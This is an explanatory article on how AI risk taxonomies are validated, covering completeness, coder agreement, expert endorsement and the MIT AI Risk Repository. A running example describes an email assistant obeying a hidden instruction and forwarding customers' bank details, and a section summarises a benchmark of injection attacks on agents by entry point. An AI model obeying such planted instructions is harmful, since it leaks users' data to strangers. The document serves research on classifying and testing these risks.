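# How taxonomies of AI risk and vulnerability are validated, and what expert agreement shows

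## What a taxonomy of AI risks claims and what it means to validate it

A taxonomy of AI risks is a set of defined categories for the ways AI can do harm, with rules for placing cases in them. Typical categories include "bias", "privacy" and "misuse". Researchers, companies and governments have produced many such taxonomies. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number at 74 or more. Publishers often describe their taxonomy as validated, which may mean that experts approved it, that several people sorted the same cases in the same way, or that past events fitted into it. These tests support different claims, which people easily confuse. The main dispute is over whether endorsement by people who work with AI shows that a taxonomy is complete or useful, or only that it looks familiar to them.

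### The basic terms

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email, looks up customer records and sends replies. A stranger sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward customers' bank details. The assistant treats the instruction as if it came from its user and forwards the details.

The harm to the customers is that a stranger has their details and may have stolen their money. A threat is an actor or event that could cause harm, here the stranger. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the harm happen, here that the assistant follows instructions from any text it reads. A risk is a possible harm, so it existed before the email arrived. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, so the leak becomes an incident once somebody records it.

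Official definitions are less consistent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions from its own publications. Its *vulnerability* entry mostly agrees with the sense above, a weakness that a threat could exploit or trigger. But one definition in its *threat* entry is "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which elsewhere would be half the definition of risk. Definitions of *incident* also vary. The OECD's proposal *Name it to tame it* requires actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment for an "incident", and calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard". If a colleague had spotted the assistant's message and stopped it, the OECD would classify the event as a hazard, while a database that includes near misses would record it as an incident.

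Most definitions of risk also include a quantity. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, gives risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of engineering risk analysis, split the idea into three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They wrote the answer as a set of triplets,

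$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, \dots, N$$

where each $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage. They noted that every $s_i$ is really a category, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. A taxonomy supplies the $s$ column. It can do that perfectly and still leave the other two columns blank.

### Who uses taxonomies

Organisations use risk taxonomies to red-team a system (attack it themselves to find its faults), assess its likely impact or audit incidents, according to *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three in use on its public records, including that of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of risks from published frameworks. The database requires each taxonomy to have "sufficient quality and completeness" but leaves responsibility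 for it with the contributors. For security engineers, a NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as summarised in the OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) entry. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) names four risks that developers of the most capable models must consider, in addition to looking for others: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A missing category leaves a type of attack untested in a red-team plan and puts a real event under the wrong heading in an incident record.

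### Six separate claims

Someone who publishes a taxonomy may be claiming any of the following:

- The categories are relevant, meaning that each one matters to the people who will use the list.
- Nothing is missing. Every case in the stated scope has a category, a property called completeness.
- The categories do not overlap, so that each case belongs in only one. This is mutual exclusivity.
- Different people apply the categories alike, and so does the same person on two occasions. This is reliability.
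- Using the taxonomy improves decisions: people find, prevent or handle more risks with it than without it. This is usefulness.
- The categories predict something, such as which systems will fail next year, or how.

Few taxonomies need all six. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development* includes completeness and mutual exclusivity in its definition of a taxonomy. The encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO) treats both as requirements of only some theories of classification. The EU Code's drafters openly gave up both, describing their five broad types of risk as "distinct but in some cases overlapping" and their list of risk sources as non-exhaustive. Finding an overlap in the Code therefore doesn't refute anything they claimed.

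Whether a taxonomy is complete also depends on its chosen scope. *Measuring What Matters (2025)*, a guide to safety testing for applications built on language models, recommends concentrating on concrete, present-day harms over abstract concerns such as existential risk, and splitting a category only where its parts need different remedies. A taxonomy that follows this advice could be complete for a hospital's chatbot but have no category for an AI system that escapes human control.

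### A five-category example

Take an invented list that the company with the email assistant might draw up: misuse, bias, unreliable output, privacy, other.

The list is relevant because all four named categories matter to the company, but without "other" it is incomplete. Employees who let the assistant write their replies for two years may lose the ability to judge whether a reply is any good, even though nobody misused the system, no data leaked and the replies were fine. La Malfa and colleagues call this capability erosion, and it accounted for 21.3% of the 8,356 workplace risk scenarios they had a language model generate.

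With "other" back on the list, the list is complete at once. But so is "misuse, other", and so is "earthquakes, other". If $U$ is the set of all cases in scope and $A$ is the set that the named categories cover, then "other" is $U \setminus A$, and

$$A \cup (U \setminus A) = U$$

whatever $A$ happens to be. The completeness comes from the definition of "other" and carries no information about AI. A manager who learns that 40 of last year's 100 cases were "other" still has no idea what to fix.

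A taxonomy with one very broad category can find a place for nearly every case and still separate few of them. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to sort five scenarios each, using three taxonomies in turn, and allowed them to answer "no good fit". With every taxonomy, the workers found a category at least 96% of the time, but with the MIT repository's list, 52% of their choices went to a single category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The researchers were testing a rival taxonomy of their own on workplace scenarios that suited it, so the 52% figure is weak evidence about how the MIT list performs in general.

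The categories in the five-category list also overlap. The leak of bank details counts as misuse because a stranger attacked the system, as a privacy case because personal data got out, and as unreliable output because the assistant sent a message its user never wanted. These categories overlap because the list mixes levels. "Misuse" describes a threat, "unreliable output" a weakness and "privacy" a harm, and one event can involve all three. Published lists have similar problems. *The AI Model Risk Catalog (2025)* compared a language model's sorting of risks with the MIT repository's own. For a risk about anonymous actors who amass resources online, the model chose malicious actors and the repository used AI system safety, and both choices seem defensible. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work at an audit firm, reduce the problem by recording each risk separately from the mechanisms that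 cause it.

The company could instead require employees to file each case under its earliest cause. This rule would make the categories mutually exclusive, but employees still might not apply them reliably. One might trace the leak to the stranger's email and file it under misuse, while another might trace it to the engineers who released an assistant that obeys any text and file it under unreliable output.

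A cruder rule, such as filing every report that mentions personal data under "privacy", would get almost everyone to classify the leak the same way. The company then encrypts its customer records, but the assistant has permission to read them and still follows instructions from strangers. The classification is highly reliable, yet it has led the company to the wrong repair.

A taxonomy also doesn't need to be complete to be useful. A list whose only entry is "privacy" leaves out nearly every risk, but a company that had never looked for leaks might find several with it, provided that someone can turn the entry into a test. A test gives an auditor results to act on, which the word "privacy" alone does not. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that a taxonomy nobody can turn into tests works as a glossary. Their worked example measures how often a model reveals personal data, using published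 benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The model disclosed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt gave no examples of disclosure, in 51% when it gave one and in 84% when it gave three.

A list can also improve a decision without predicting future cases well. Suppose most of last year's cases were bias, and the company used the list to reduce them. This year it lets the assistant make payments, and most of the new cases are misuse, so a forecast based on the list would have been wrong.

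### Validity and reliability

Psychologists developed most of the vocabulary for these questions because they had to defend tests of things that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed (2026)* recounts that a test was at first considered valid for whatever it predicted. Later theorists added other kinds of evidence, and the psychologist Samuel Messick eventually brought them together under one concept. On this view, validity is a property of what people infer from the results and do with them, rather than of the test itself. The same holds for a taxonomy, so a claim that one is "validated" is incomplete unless it says for what purpose. The evidence may support using a taxonomy to organise a discussion but not using it to certify that a company has checked for every risk.

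*Measurement Without Validity (2026)*, a paper on the evaluation of AI agents, separates three kinds of evidence. Content validity concerns whether a test covers the full scope of its subject rather than only the part that is easy to measure. For a taxonomy, this means that the categories are relevant and complete. Criterion validity concerns whether results agree with an outside measure taken at the same time or later. A taxonomy has it if, for example, the systems that auditors flag under "unreliable output" later fail more often than the others. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If "misuse" picks out a real kind of case, then cases under that heading should tend to show other signs of a hostile actor, such as a forged sender address, and should not differ from other cases in irrelevant features, such as the length of the report.

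Messick's two main threats to the validity of psychological tests apply well to taxonomies, although the analogy is loose because a taxonomy labels cases rather than scoring people. The first threat is that a test may leave out part of its subject, as a taxonomy does when it lacks a category. The second is that scores may depend on something irrelevant, as labels do when they reflect a journalist's choice of words more than the event.

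Reliability is a weaker requirement than validity, since it requires only that people classify the same cases the same way. Ten people who put every case in the alphabetically first category would agree perfectly but learn nothing about the cases. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but no agreement statistic can show that the shared answer is a good one. Validity still depends on reliability, because if two coders disagree about half the cases, a count of "misuse" cases depends mainly on which of them did the counting.

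Endorsement is a stated judgment by experts or practitioners that a taxonomy is clear, complete or relevant. It is harder to classify because the same questionnaire answer could be evidence of either of two kinds of validity. If the experts compare the taxonomy with what else they know about AI risks, their endorsement can be evidence of content validity. If they react only to the taxonomy itself, it is evidence of what psychologists call face validity, meaning that the taxonomy looks right.

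### Why completeness is the hardest claim to test

People can judge whether a taxonomy's categories are relevant by looking at them, but to judge whether the taxonomy is complete, they have to think of cases it leaves out. One case that fits no category refutes a claim of completeness, but even a thousand cases that fit don't prove it, because the next one might not fit.

Engineers faced this problem long before AI. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s analysis of accidents at US nuclear plants, objected that a finite list of scenarios can't cover an infinite reality, and they worried most about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete, but they didn't agree that the plants should therefore not be built, because an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They added an "other" category, $s_{N+1}$, which made the list "logically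 complete". They admitted that this looks like a trick, but argued that it replaces a vague worry with a question that has a numerical answer, namely what probability to assign to the new category. They argued that there is always some evidence for this estimate, because no scenario in the category has happened yet, or it would already be on the list.

That evidence is weaker for AI because it depends on people noticing and recording what happens. La Malfa and colleagues point out that incident databases hold only harms that somebody observed, reported and made public. A slow loss of skill across a workforce, for example, may never be reported.

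Any test of completeness therefore has to include cases from outside the list. One method is to have cases labelled without showing the labeller the categories, then check whether the labels reveal a gap. *The AI Risk Observatory (2026)*, a study of what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, asked a language model to invent its own labels for 100 mentions of AI risk. The model gave usable answers for 96 of them, with 107 different labels, which the researchers merged by hand into eight themes. None of the themes pointed to a category missing from their list of ten. The researchers limited this finding to major themes in the sample, and noted that it did not validate four of their categories, which were absent from the sample. The mentions also came from passages already labelled as AI risks, so the test could not reveal a risk that the labellers had failed to recognise. Merging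 107 labels into eight themes could also have hidden an unfamiliar risk within a familiar theme.

Other sources of cases have different gaps. La Malfa and colleagues built their taxonomy from 8,356 generated scenarios and 233 recorded incidents and failures. None of the generated scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks, so that category came entirely from the recorded cases. If they had used only the generated scenarios, they would have left the category out, and every scenario would still have fitted the taxonomy.

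The usual tests differ in which of the six claims they address:

| Kind of test | What the testers do | Claim it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Check against published frameworks | Look for risks on other lists that have no category on this one | Nothing is missing, relative to those lists |
| Check against design criteria | Inspect the definitions and rules for gaps and shared ground | Nothing is missing; categories do not overlap |
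| Interviews and questionnaires | Ask practitioners whether the categories are clear and matter to their work | Categories are relevant |
| Missing-category experiment | Remove a category and see whether people notice | Whether a judgment that nothing is missing deserves trust |
| Delphi panel (a survey in several anonymous rounds) | Show experts the group's answers and let them revise their own | Categories are relevant, in the experts' judgment |
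| Agreement between coders | Have several people sort the same cases separately | Different people apply the categories alike |
| Coverage test | Count what share of a set of cases fits the categories | Nothing is missing, among cases of that kind |
| Comparison of users | Give the taxonomy to some people and not to others, then compare their work | Using it improves decisions |
| Forecast test | Use the categories to predict later events, then check | Categories predict something |

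## Checks against published frameworks and design criteria

A designer can test a taxonomy without recruiting anyone, either by checking it against a list of design criteria or by comparing it with other people's published work. Both tests take little effort, but in both the designer may end up judging their own work.

### Rules for when to stop revising

Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) provide a widely used list of criteria in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in computing and business. Thirty did not identify a method, and in 24 the designers seemed simply to have chosen categories that made sense to them.

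They proposed a loop instead. The designer first picks a theme that every category must serve. The designer then either sorts some real objects and names what they have in common, or proposes categories from theory and looks for objects that fit. After each round the designer revises the taxonomy, and the loop stops when a set of "ending conditions" holds. Formally, a taxonomy $T$ is a set of dimensions $D_i$, each with at least two characteristics $C_{ij}$:

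$$T = \{D_i,\ i = 1, \dots, n \mid D_i = \{C_{ij},\ j = 1, \dots, k_i;\ k_i \ge 2\}\}$$

Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. In the worked example, a taxonomy of mobile phone applications, the first round covered three applications and produced two dimensions: whether people use the application in real time, and whether information flows one way or both. Mobile TV, for example, is real-time and one-way. Because both dimensions were new, the rules required another round, which covered five more applications.

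There are eight objective ending conditions:

1. The designer has examined every object, or a representative sample.
2. The last round merged or split no objects.
3. Every characteristic has at least one object.
4. The last round added no dimensions or characteristics.
5. The last round merged or split no dimensions or characteristics.
6. No dimension duplicates another.
7. No characteristic duplicates another in its dimension.
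8. No combination of characteristics appears twice.

Five more conditions are subjective. The taxonomy should be concise, robust (able to tell objects apart), comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

Most of the objective conditions concern how the taxonomy is organized internally or whether the designer has stopped changing it. Only the requirement for a representative sample makes the designer look at cases they might have missed. A designer who examines only familiar cases in the last round will probably find nothing to change.

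Nickerson and colleagues tell the designer to find an object for an empty category or delete the category. This rule is a problem for a list of risks because, if the objects are recorded incidents, the list would lose every category of harm that has not happened yet.

Nickerson and colleagues call the subjective conditions necessary but not sufficient for a taxonomy to be useful. The only sufficient condition they offer is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is tautological. They treat evaluation as a separate stage after the taxonomy is built. Designers may choose which objective conditions to apply, and the mobile phone example uses only two.

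### A designer's own grades

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) uses all thirteen conditions to assess a finished taxonomy of people who might use an AI model to build weapons of mass destruction or attack computer systems. Zhang wrote the taxonomy mainly for developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which nobody can recall once they are public.

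The taxonomy has six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Five of the attributes have five tiers and one has four. Financial capacity, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million. A profile takes one tier from each attribute, which allows $5^5 \times 4 = 12{,}500$ profiles.

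Zhang judges that the taxonomy meets every condition. Some of these judgments are clearly correct. For example, no two profiles can be the same, because any two differ in at least one tier, but this would be true of any grid, even one with useless rows.

Other grades are more generous. The taxonomy classifies attackers, so the first condition requires Zhang to have examined a representative sample of them. Zhang answers that the attributes, drawn from four bodies of work, came from a "full review" of the literature on threats, but elsewhere in the same chapter describes that review as "targeted". Zhang did use records of real attacks to set the tiers for money and time, including the costs of forty terrorist plots in Europe, but never reports sorting a sample of attackers into the whole grid. To show that no tier is empty, Zhang relies on "plausible" attackers. This keeps categories for attacks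 that have not happened, but it makes the condition very easy to meet, since a designer can imagine an attacker for almost any tier.

Applying the categories reveals faults that the grades missed. One of Zhang's two worked profiles describes a radicalised microbiology student with little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces. Under Zhang's definitions, the student's technical sophistication is "Basic", but the profile lists it as "Intermediate", the tier for people who run their own models. The tiers also overlap, although Zhang says they do not. A band of twenty with an informal leader and no defined roles is a "Group" by its structure and "Specialized" by its size.

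Self-grading is still worth doing because it makes designers look for duplicates and empty categories, and gives readers specific claims to check, such as the claim about overlap. An admitted failure would also be informative, because the conditions are supposed to be necessary. But readers learn very little from a full set of passes. The conditions are stopping rules, so a designer who follows them keeps revising until every one is met. If good and bad taxonomies are both published with thirteen passes, readers cannot use the passes to tell them apart.

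Self-grading also cannot reveal what the designer's theme excludes. Zhang's taxonomy covers the capacities that help an attacker cause harm, so none of its attributes records motive. It can be comprehensive by that standard and still give a thief and a terrorist the same profile.

### How researchers built the MIT AI Risk Repository

Comparing a taxonomy with published frameworks at least brings in other people's ideas. The MIT AI Risk Repository does this on a large scale. Its current version, published in the journal *Patterns* as *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), draws 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Of its two taxonomies, the Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the Causal Taxonomy sorts them by how they arise.

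*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes its method in detail in a revision of April 2025, when the database held 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks. The team had begun a year earlier with a keyword search of Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven preprint servers. Together with later suggestions, this gave 17,288 documents. Software ranked them by likely relevance, and two reviewers read titles and abstracts until further reading seemed unlikely to turn up more relevant papers, leaving 9,343 documents unread. The software placed one of four papers that the team already considered essential several thousand places down the list, which the team blamed on a bug. A second ranking model brought that paper up almost at once.

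The reviewers read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The database search found only 21 of these. Another 13 came from following citations, and experts suggested nine. The reviewers excluded documents in languages other than English and those about a single industry, place or category of risk.

Slattery and colleagues built the taxonomies using "best-fit framework synthesis", in which researchers choose an existing framework, sort their material into it, and revise it to accommodate whatever doesn't fit. The team needed two starting frameworks because some authors classified risks by cause and others by type of harm.

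For causes, they chose a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which crosses two stages (before and after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, from within the AI system) to give eight pathways to dangerous AI. For harms, they chose a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which has six areas and 20 subcategories. They chose both partly because other researchers cited them often and partly for their breadth. A citation count measures how familiar a framework is, and it may also predict how well later frameworks will fit it, since their writers had probably read it. Three papers by Weidinger's group are among the 65 documents, so part of the material was bound to fit her group's taxonomy.

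One researcher began the Domain Taxonomy by sorting 100 risks into Weidinger's categories. The risks that most often did not fit concerned technical failures and security, and the team added a seventh area for failures and limitations of AI systems. After the researcher sorted another 100 risks, the team broadened labels that had applied only to language models. The researcher then sorted the remaining 577 of the original 777 risks. After comments from co-authors, the team split one subdomain into one for AI systems that pursue their own goals and one for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. This brought the total to 23 subdomains, and the team considered the taxonomy complete for the risks in the database.

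Nickerson's rules would have required another round, because the last one had split a category. Slattery and colleagues had not adopted those rules, but they cite them as best practice and say that existing AI risk taxonomies do not meet that standard. They also acknowledge that their domains overlap. When a risk fit several domains, the coder chose the most relevant one.

The Causal Taxonomy uses an "other" option to keep its categories from overlapping. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Anything unclear or mixed goes under "other", which in April 2025 held 20% of risks for cause, 31% for intent and 25% for timing. As in the company's five-category list, "other" also guarantees that every risk has a category.

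One reviewer extracted each risk from its source, and another assigned the categories, discussing difficult cases with the team. The researchers warn that this leaves room for errors and subjective bias. Nobody coded the whole set a second time, so the repository's own coding does not show how often another person would have chosen different categories.

The team describes its method as a systematic review followed by "an expert consultation". The consultation mainly asked experts which documents were missing, rather than whether they approved of the categories. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the experts and others recommended 44 documents, of which 22 qualified. At least seven of the 22 date from 2023 or earlier, so they already existed when the original search missed them. Four experts and potential users did review a draft of one taxonomy, the causal one. One objected that "actor" blurred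 the difference between an agent and a tool, since people kill with guns but guns are not actors. The team changed the word to "entity".

### How much each framework covers

In the repository's April 2025 version, the average framework mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains. The broadest, by Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues, mentioned 19. When the repository launched, Peter Slattery told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that he was worried decision-makers would rely on incomplete overviews and develop "collective blind spots". The low average supports that concern for anyone who relies on a single framework.

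The average also depends on how finely the repository divides its subject. The same documents covered a third of the subdomains but about 65% of the seven domains. A framework that mentions fraud but not cyberattacks counts as covering the "malicious actors and misuse" domain, even though it misses one of its subdomains. Many of the frameworks were never meant to cover everything, so low coverage is not necessarily a fault.

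Combining partial lists fills gaps, but some of the repository's categories depend on very few documents. Only two of the 65 documents discussed the welfare and rights of AI systems, and one of them was added after the first version. If the original search had missed the other, a 2016 conference paper, the first version would probably have had no such category.

### The twenty-fourth subdomain

When Slattery and colleagues released the first version in August 2024, it had 23 subdomains. By April 2025 they had added one more, "multi-agent risks", which covers harms that arise from the way AI systems interact. For example, two companies' pricing systems might learn to keep prices high together, even though neither would do so alone. The new subdomain came from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues. *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement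 of that report, lists three main types of failure: systems with shared goals fail to coordinate, systems with different goals come into conflict, or systems collude when they shouldn't. The foundation describes these risks as distinct from those of single agents, which most research had focused on.

The first version was therefore incomplete as a taxonomy of AI risks in general. A coder could have stretched "lack of capability or robustness" to include colluding pricing systems, but the team evidently thought the existing categories inadequate. The taxonomy could still have been complete for the 777 risks they had collected, as they claimed, but that narrower claim did not cover risks outside the collection.

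This is the main limit of synthesis. As before, $U$ is everything in scope and $A$ is what the categories cover. Let $P$ be the published risks that the researchers found. The researchers revise the categories until, as nearly as possible,

$$P \subseteq A$$

Completeness requires $U \subseteq A$. The researchers chose $A$ after seeing $P$, so the fit between them is a product of the method and cannot test the result. In April 2025 the Domain Taxonomy accommodated 1,409 of the 1,612 risks, or 87%, which measures how far the revision succeeded. The other 203 are a better place to look for a missing category, although some may have been too vague to classify. In the causal coding, the team set aside 135 entries for lack of information and 87 because they did not meet its definition of risk.

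Frameworks added later provide a fairer test because they played no part in the original design. The 22 added by April 2025 contributed 835 more risks and required one new subdomain. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records nine more additions in December, which left the number of subdomains at 24. Two of those nine classified real incidents, 499 in one and 135 in the other, so the test was not limited to hypothetical risks. This is respectable evidence that the taxonomy can accommodate new publications, but weaker evidence that it is complete, since broad categories can fit almost anything and later writers may have missed the same risks as earlier ones.

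### Correcting a living database

Slattery and colleagues have a good reply to the criticism that their repository is incomplete. They present it as a "living" database and a starting point, and they invite the public to report missing documents and risks. The repository added a category for multi-agent risks within months of the report that described them, while a fixed list would still lack it. Because the field changes so quickly, a repository that is easy to correct may be more useful than one that is nearly complete when published.

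Corrections still depend on someone noticing the gap, and the rules for including documents can make that harder. The team normally excludes documents about only one category of risk. Hammond's report, which exposed the gap, nearly fit that description because the coders found nothing in it that belonged to any other subdomain, and a strict reviewer might have excluded it.

Corrections also take time. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), the team said it planned to publish an update every quarter in 2025, but its version history lists only two that year, in April and December. Anyone who uses the categories between updates, as the organisers of one Delphi panel did, also takes on any gaps that haven't yet been fixed.

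## Interviews and questionnaires with practitioners

The team behind the MIT repository mainly asked experts which documents it had missed. Taxonomy designers who consult practitioners are more likely to ask about the categories. They recruit people who build, attack or manage AI systems, show them the taxonomy, ask whether it is clear, relevant and complete, and revise it based on the answers.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah et al., 2026) sorts 385 faults from public software projects into 34 types. The faults are in agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email, files and web browsers. After a trial run with two academics and two industry practitioners, Shah and colleagues rewrote several definitions to make the boundaries clearer. Then 145 developers reviewed the full taxonomy, rated the relevance of each type from 1 to 5, and described anything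 they thought was missing.

Relevance ratings are easy to collect, but raters can easily inflate them. Shah and colleagues compared the average ratings with 3, the midpoint of the scale. A developer who wants to be encouraging may give nearly everything a 4, so a useless category could pass. The researchers also computed Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too. Alpha would be perfect if half the developers gave every item a 4 and the other half gave every item a 5, even though nobody had distinguished between any two items.

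Questions about experience give firmer evidence, because a developer who has encountered a fault knows that it exists. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) covers software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. The researchers asked 55 developers whether they had encountered each of 45 faults and, if so, how severe it was and how hard to diagnose. This method favours common faults. Few developers in any group will have encountered a fault that occurs once in ten years, even if it wipes out a company's records.

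### Asking before showing the list

Suppose the company with the email assistant shows its employees the list "misuse, bias, unreliable output, privacy, other" and asks whether anything is missing. Many will think of an example that fits each category and say no. If the company asks what has gone wrong or could go wrong with the assistant before showing the list, somebody may answer that the new recruits can no longer write a letter of complaint without it. That answer fits only under "other", so the company has found a gap in its named categories.

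The order of the questions matters because a list directs people's attention to what is on it. In experiments with incomplete diagrams of car faults, people noticed little of what was missing. Yet in both fault studies, the developers worked through the categories before they were asked about omissions. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) describes a questionnaire with the same order. The researchers, who had collected 10,756 developers' email addresses, first asked whether people had met each fault and invited missing ones at the end. They also left general programming faults, one of the taxonomy's categories, out of the questionnaire, so a developer who noticed a gap would have had to guess whether the omitted category covered it.

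Open questions also have drawbacks. In the labelling test from *The AI Risk Observatory*, many of the labels the language model invented were near-duplicates, such as two wordings for fraud. The researchers concluded that such labels would be impractical for tracking trends unless someone merged them. People also forget risks that they would recognise on a list, so a category that nobody mentions unprompted may still be needed.

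An interviewer can get most of the benefit of both methods by asking the open question first and showing the list afterwards. Showing the list first doesn't work, because it would influence participants' answers to the open question.

### Saturation

The usual rule is to stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which further interviews yield no new categories. Researchers often treat saturation as evidence that their categories are complete.

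Some arithmetic shows how much it can support. Suppose that a share $p$ of the people whom the researchers might interview would mention a certain risk, and that the researchers choose people at random. The probability that $n$ interviews all miss the risk is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If the researchers stop after three consecutive interviews that add nothing new, a risk that one practitioner in ten would mention has a 73% chance ($0.9^3$) of not coming up in those three. Over twenty interviews, that chance falls to 12%. But a risk that only one practitioner in a hundred would mention still has an 82% chance of not coming up in twenty interviews, and a risk that nobody in the pool would mention won't come up however many are held. Saturation is therefore good evidence that the interviews have covered what many people in the pool know, but not what only a few of them know.

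In the study of MCP servers, none of the 55 developers described a fault that the researchers considered a new category. If the 55 were a random sample, a fault that one developer in twenty would have reported had a 6% chance of going unreported. For a fault that one in a hundred would have reported, the chance was 58%. The taxonomy is therefore unlikely to have missed a fault that many developers know about, as long as those who knew of one would have entered it in the text box.

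Saturation also depends on how broad the categories are. Researchers who sort every answer into "human error", "machine error" or "both" will reach it almost immediately. It depends on fresh material too. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* claims saturation in the coding itself because the fifth and last round produced no new structural category, but that round re-sorted the same 833 online discussions of faults that the categories were built from.

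The researchers' keyword filter also limited what they could find. They had kept only discussions containing at least one of 31 keywords that two of them judged relevant to MCP, so faults that developers described only in other words never reached the first round.

### The EvoRiskBench user study

In *EvoRiskBench*, Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners for their opinions and also had them use the categories. The benchmark is a set of 450 test attacks on agents in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email to a company's assistant.

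The researchers classify every attack by its entry point and its effect. The entry point is where the instructions get in, and it can be any of nine: the agent's memory, retrieved documents, command execution, files, network access, messages from other agents, tasks delegated to subordinate agents, MCP services and add-on skills. The effect is the direct technical result, and it can be any of five: disclosure of information, unauthorised access, tampering with data, destruction, and exhaustion of resources. The benchmark has ten attacks for each of the 45 combinations, so it would not test a tenth entry point, if one exists.

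Twenty volunteers with backgrounds in AI security, software security or agent development assessed the categories. On average they rated their own familiarity with agents at 4.10 out of 5.

| Measure | Entry points | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Average clarity, out of 5 | 4.24 | 4.51 |
| Average distinctiveness, out of 5 | 3.91 | 4.18 |
| Agreed that coverage was good | 100% | 95% |
| Reported no obvious missing category | 75% | 85% |

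All 20 respondents agreed that the taxonomy covered entry points well, but only 15 reported that no category was obviously missing. The other five may have thought that coverage could be good without being complete, been unsure about a possible gap, or agreed out of politeness. Kuang and colleagues deserve credit for publishing both figures, because the first alone would have suggested unanimous approval of the taxonomy.

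A single real gap is enough to make a taxonomy incomplete, so what the five had in mind matters more than the 75% figure. Kuang and colleagues report that the comments were mostly about a few unclear boundaries, particularly between categories involving communication and delegation. They used the comments to refine definitions and examples, and left the high-level taxonomy unchanged. That may have been the right decision, because a suggested category can duplicate an existing one or fall outside the scope, which excludes openly malicious users. But they do not list the suggestions or their reasons for rejecting them, so readers cannot check the decision.

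The volunteers also classified 11 scenarios without seeing the intended answers. The most common answer matched the intended one every time, and between 75% and 100% of the volunteers agreed on each scenario. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.841 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.904 for entry points and 0.723 for effects.

This is better evidence of clarity than the ratings, because people who only think they understand a category will misapply it. But only six of the scenarios tested entry points, so at least three of the nine entry points were never the intended answer. If the untested ones included delegation and communication between agents, which the volunteers found hardest to separate, the high kappa came from the easier categories.

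The scenarios also could not reveal missing categories, because the researchers already had a category in mind for each scenario. To test completeness in the same session, they could have added attacks collected by someone who had not seen the taxonomy and allowed "none of these" as an answer.

### The best case for endorsement

Psychologists have a more careful version of this procedure, called content validation, for checking whether the questions in a test belong there. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple ratio for it. Each member of a panel judges whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If $n_e$ of the $N$ judges call the item essential, its content validity ratio is

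$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if nobody does. If 19 of 20 judges call it essential, the ratio is $(19 - 10)/10 = 0.9$. If each judge decided by tossing a coin, at least 19 would call the item essential about once in 50,000 attempts, so a score that high is very unlikely to be due to chance.

People who do the work are often the best authority on what is relevant to it. Experienced electricians know whether an electrician needs to read wiring diagrams, and it is hard to think of an outside measurement that would prove them wrong. Similarly, if 19 of 20 security engineers call "misuse" an essential category, a company has good reason to keep it. Experts can also reject categories that seem impressive in theory but never arise in practice. Ranking by Lawshe's ratio is a reasonable way for a designer to cut 40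 candidate categories to ten.

However, the ratio is calculated separately for each item on the list, so a missing category has no $n_e$ and goes undetected. Averaging the ratios doesn't reveal the gap either. Suppose 20 judges give "privacy" a ratio of 1, "bias" and "misuse" 0.9 each, and "unreliable output" 0.6. The average is 0.85. If the designer deletes "unreliable output", the average rises to 0.93, even though the list is now missing a category that 16 of the 20 judges considered essential.

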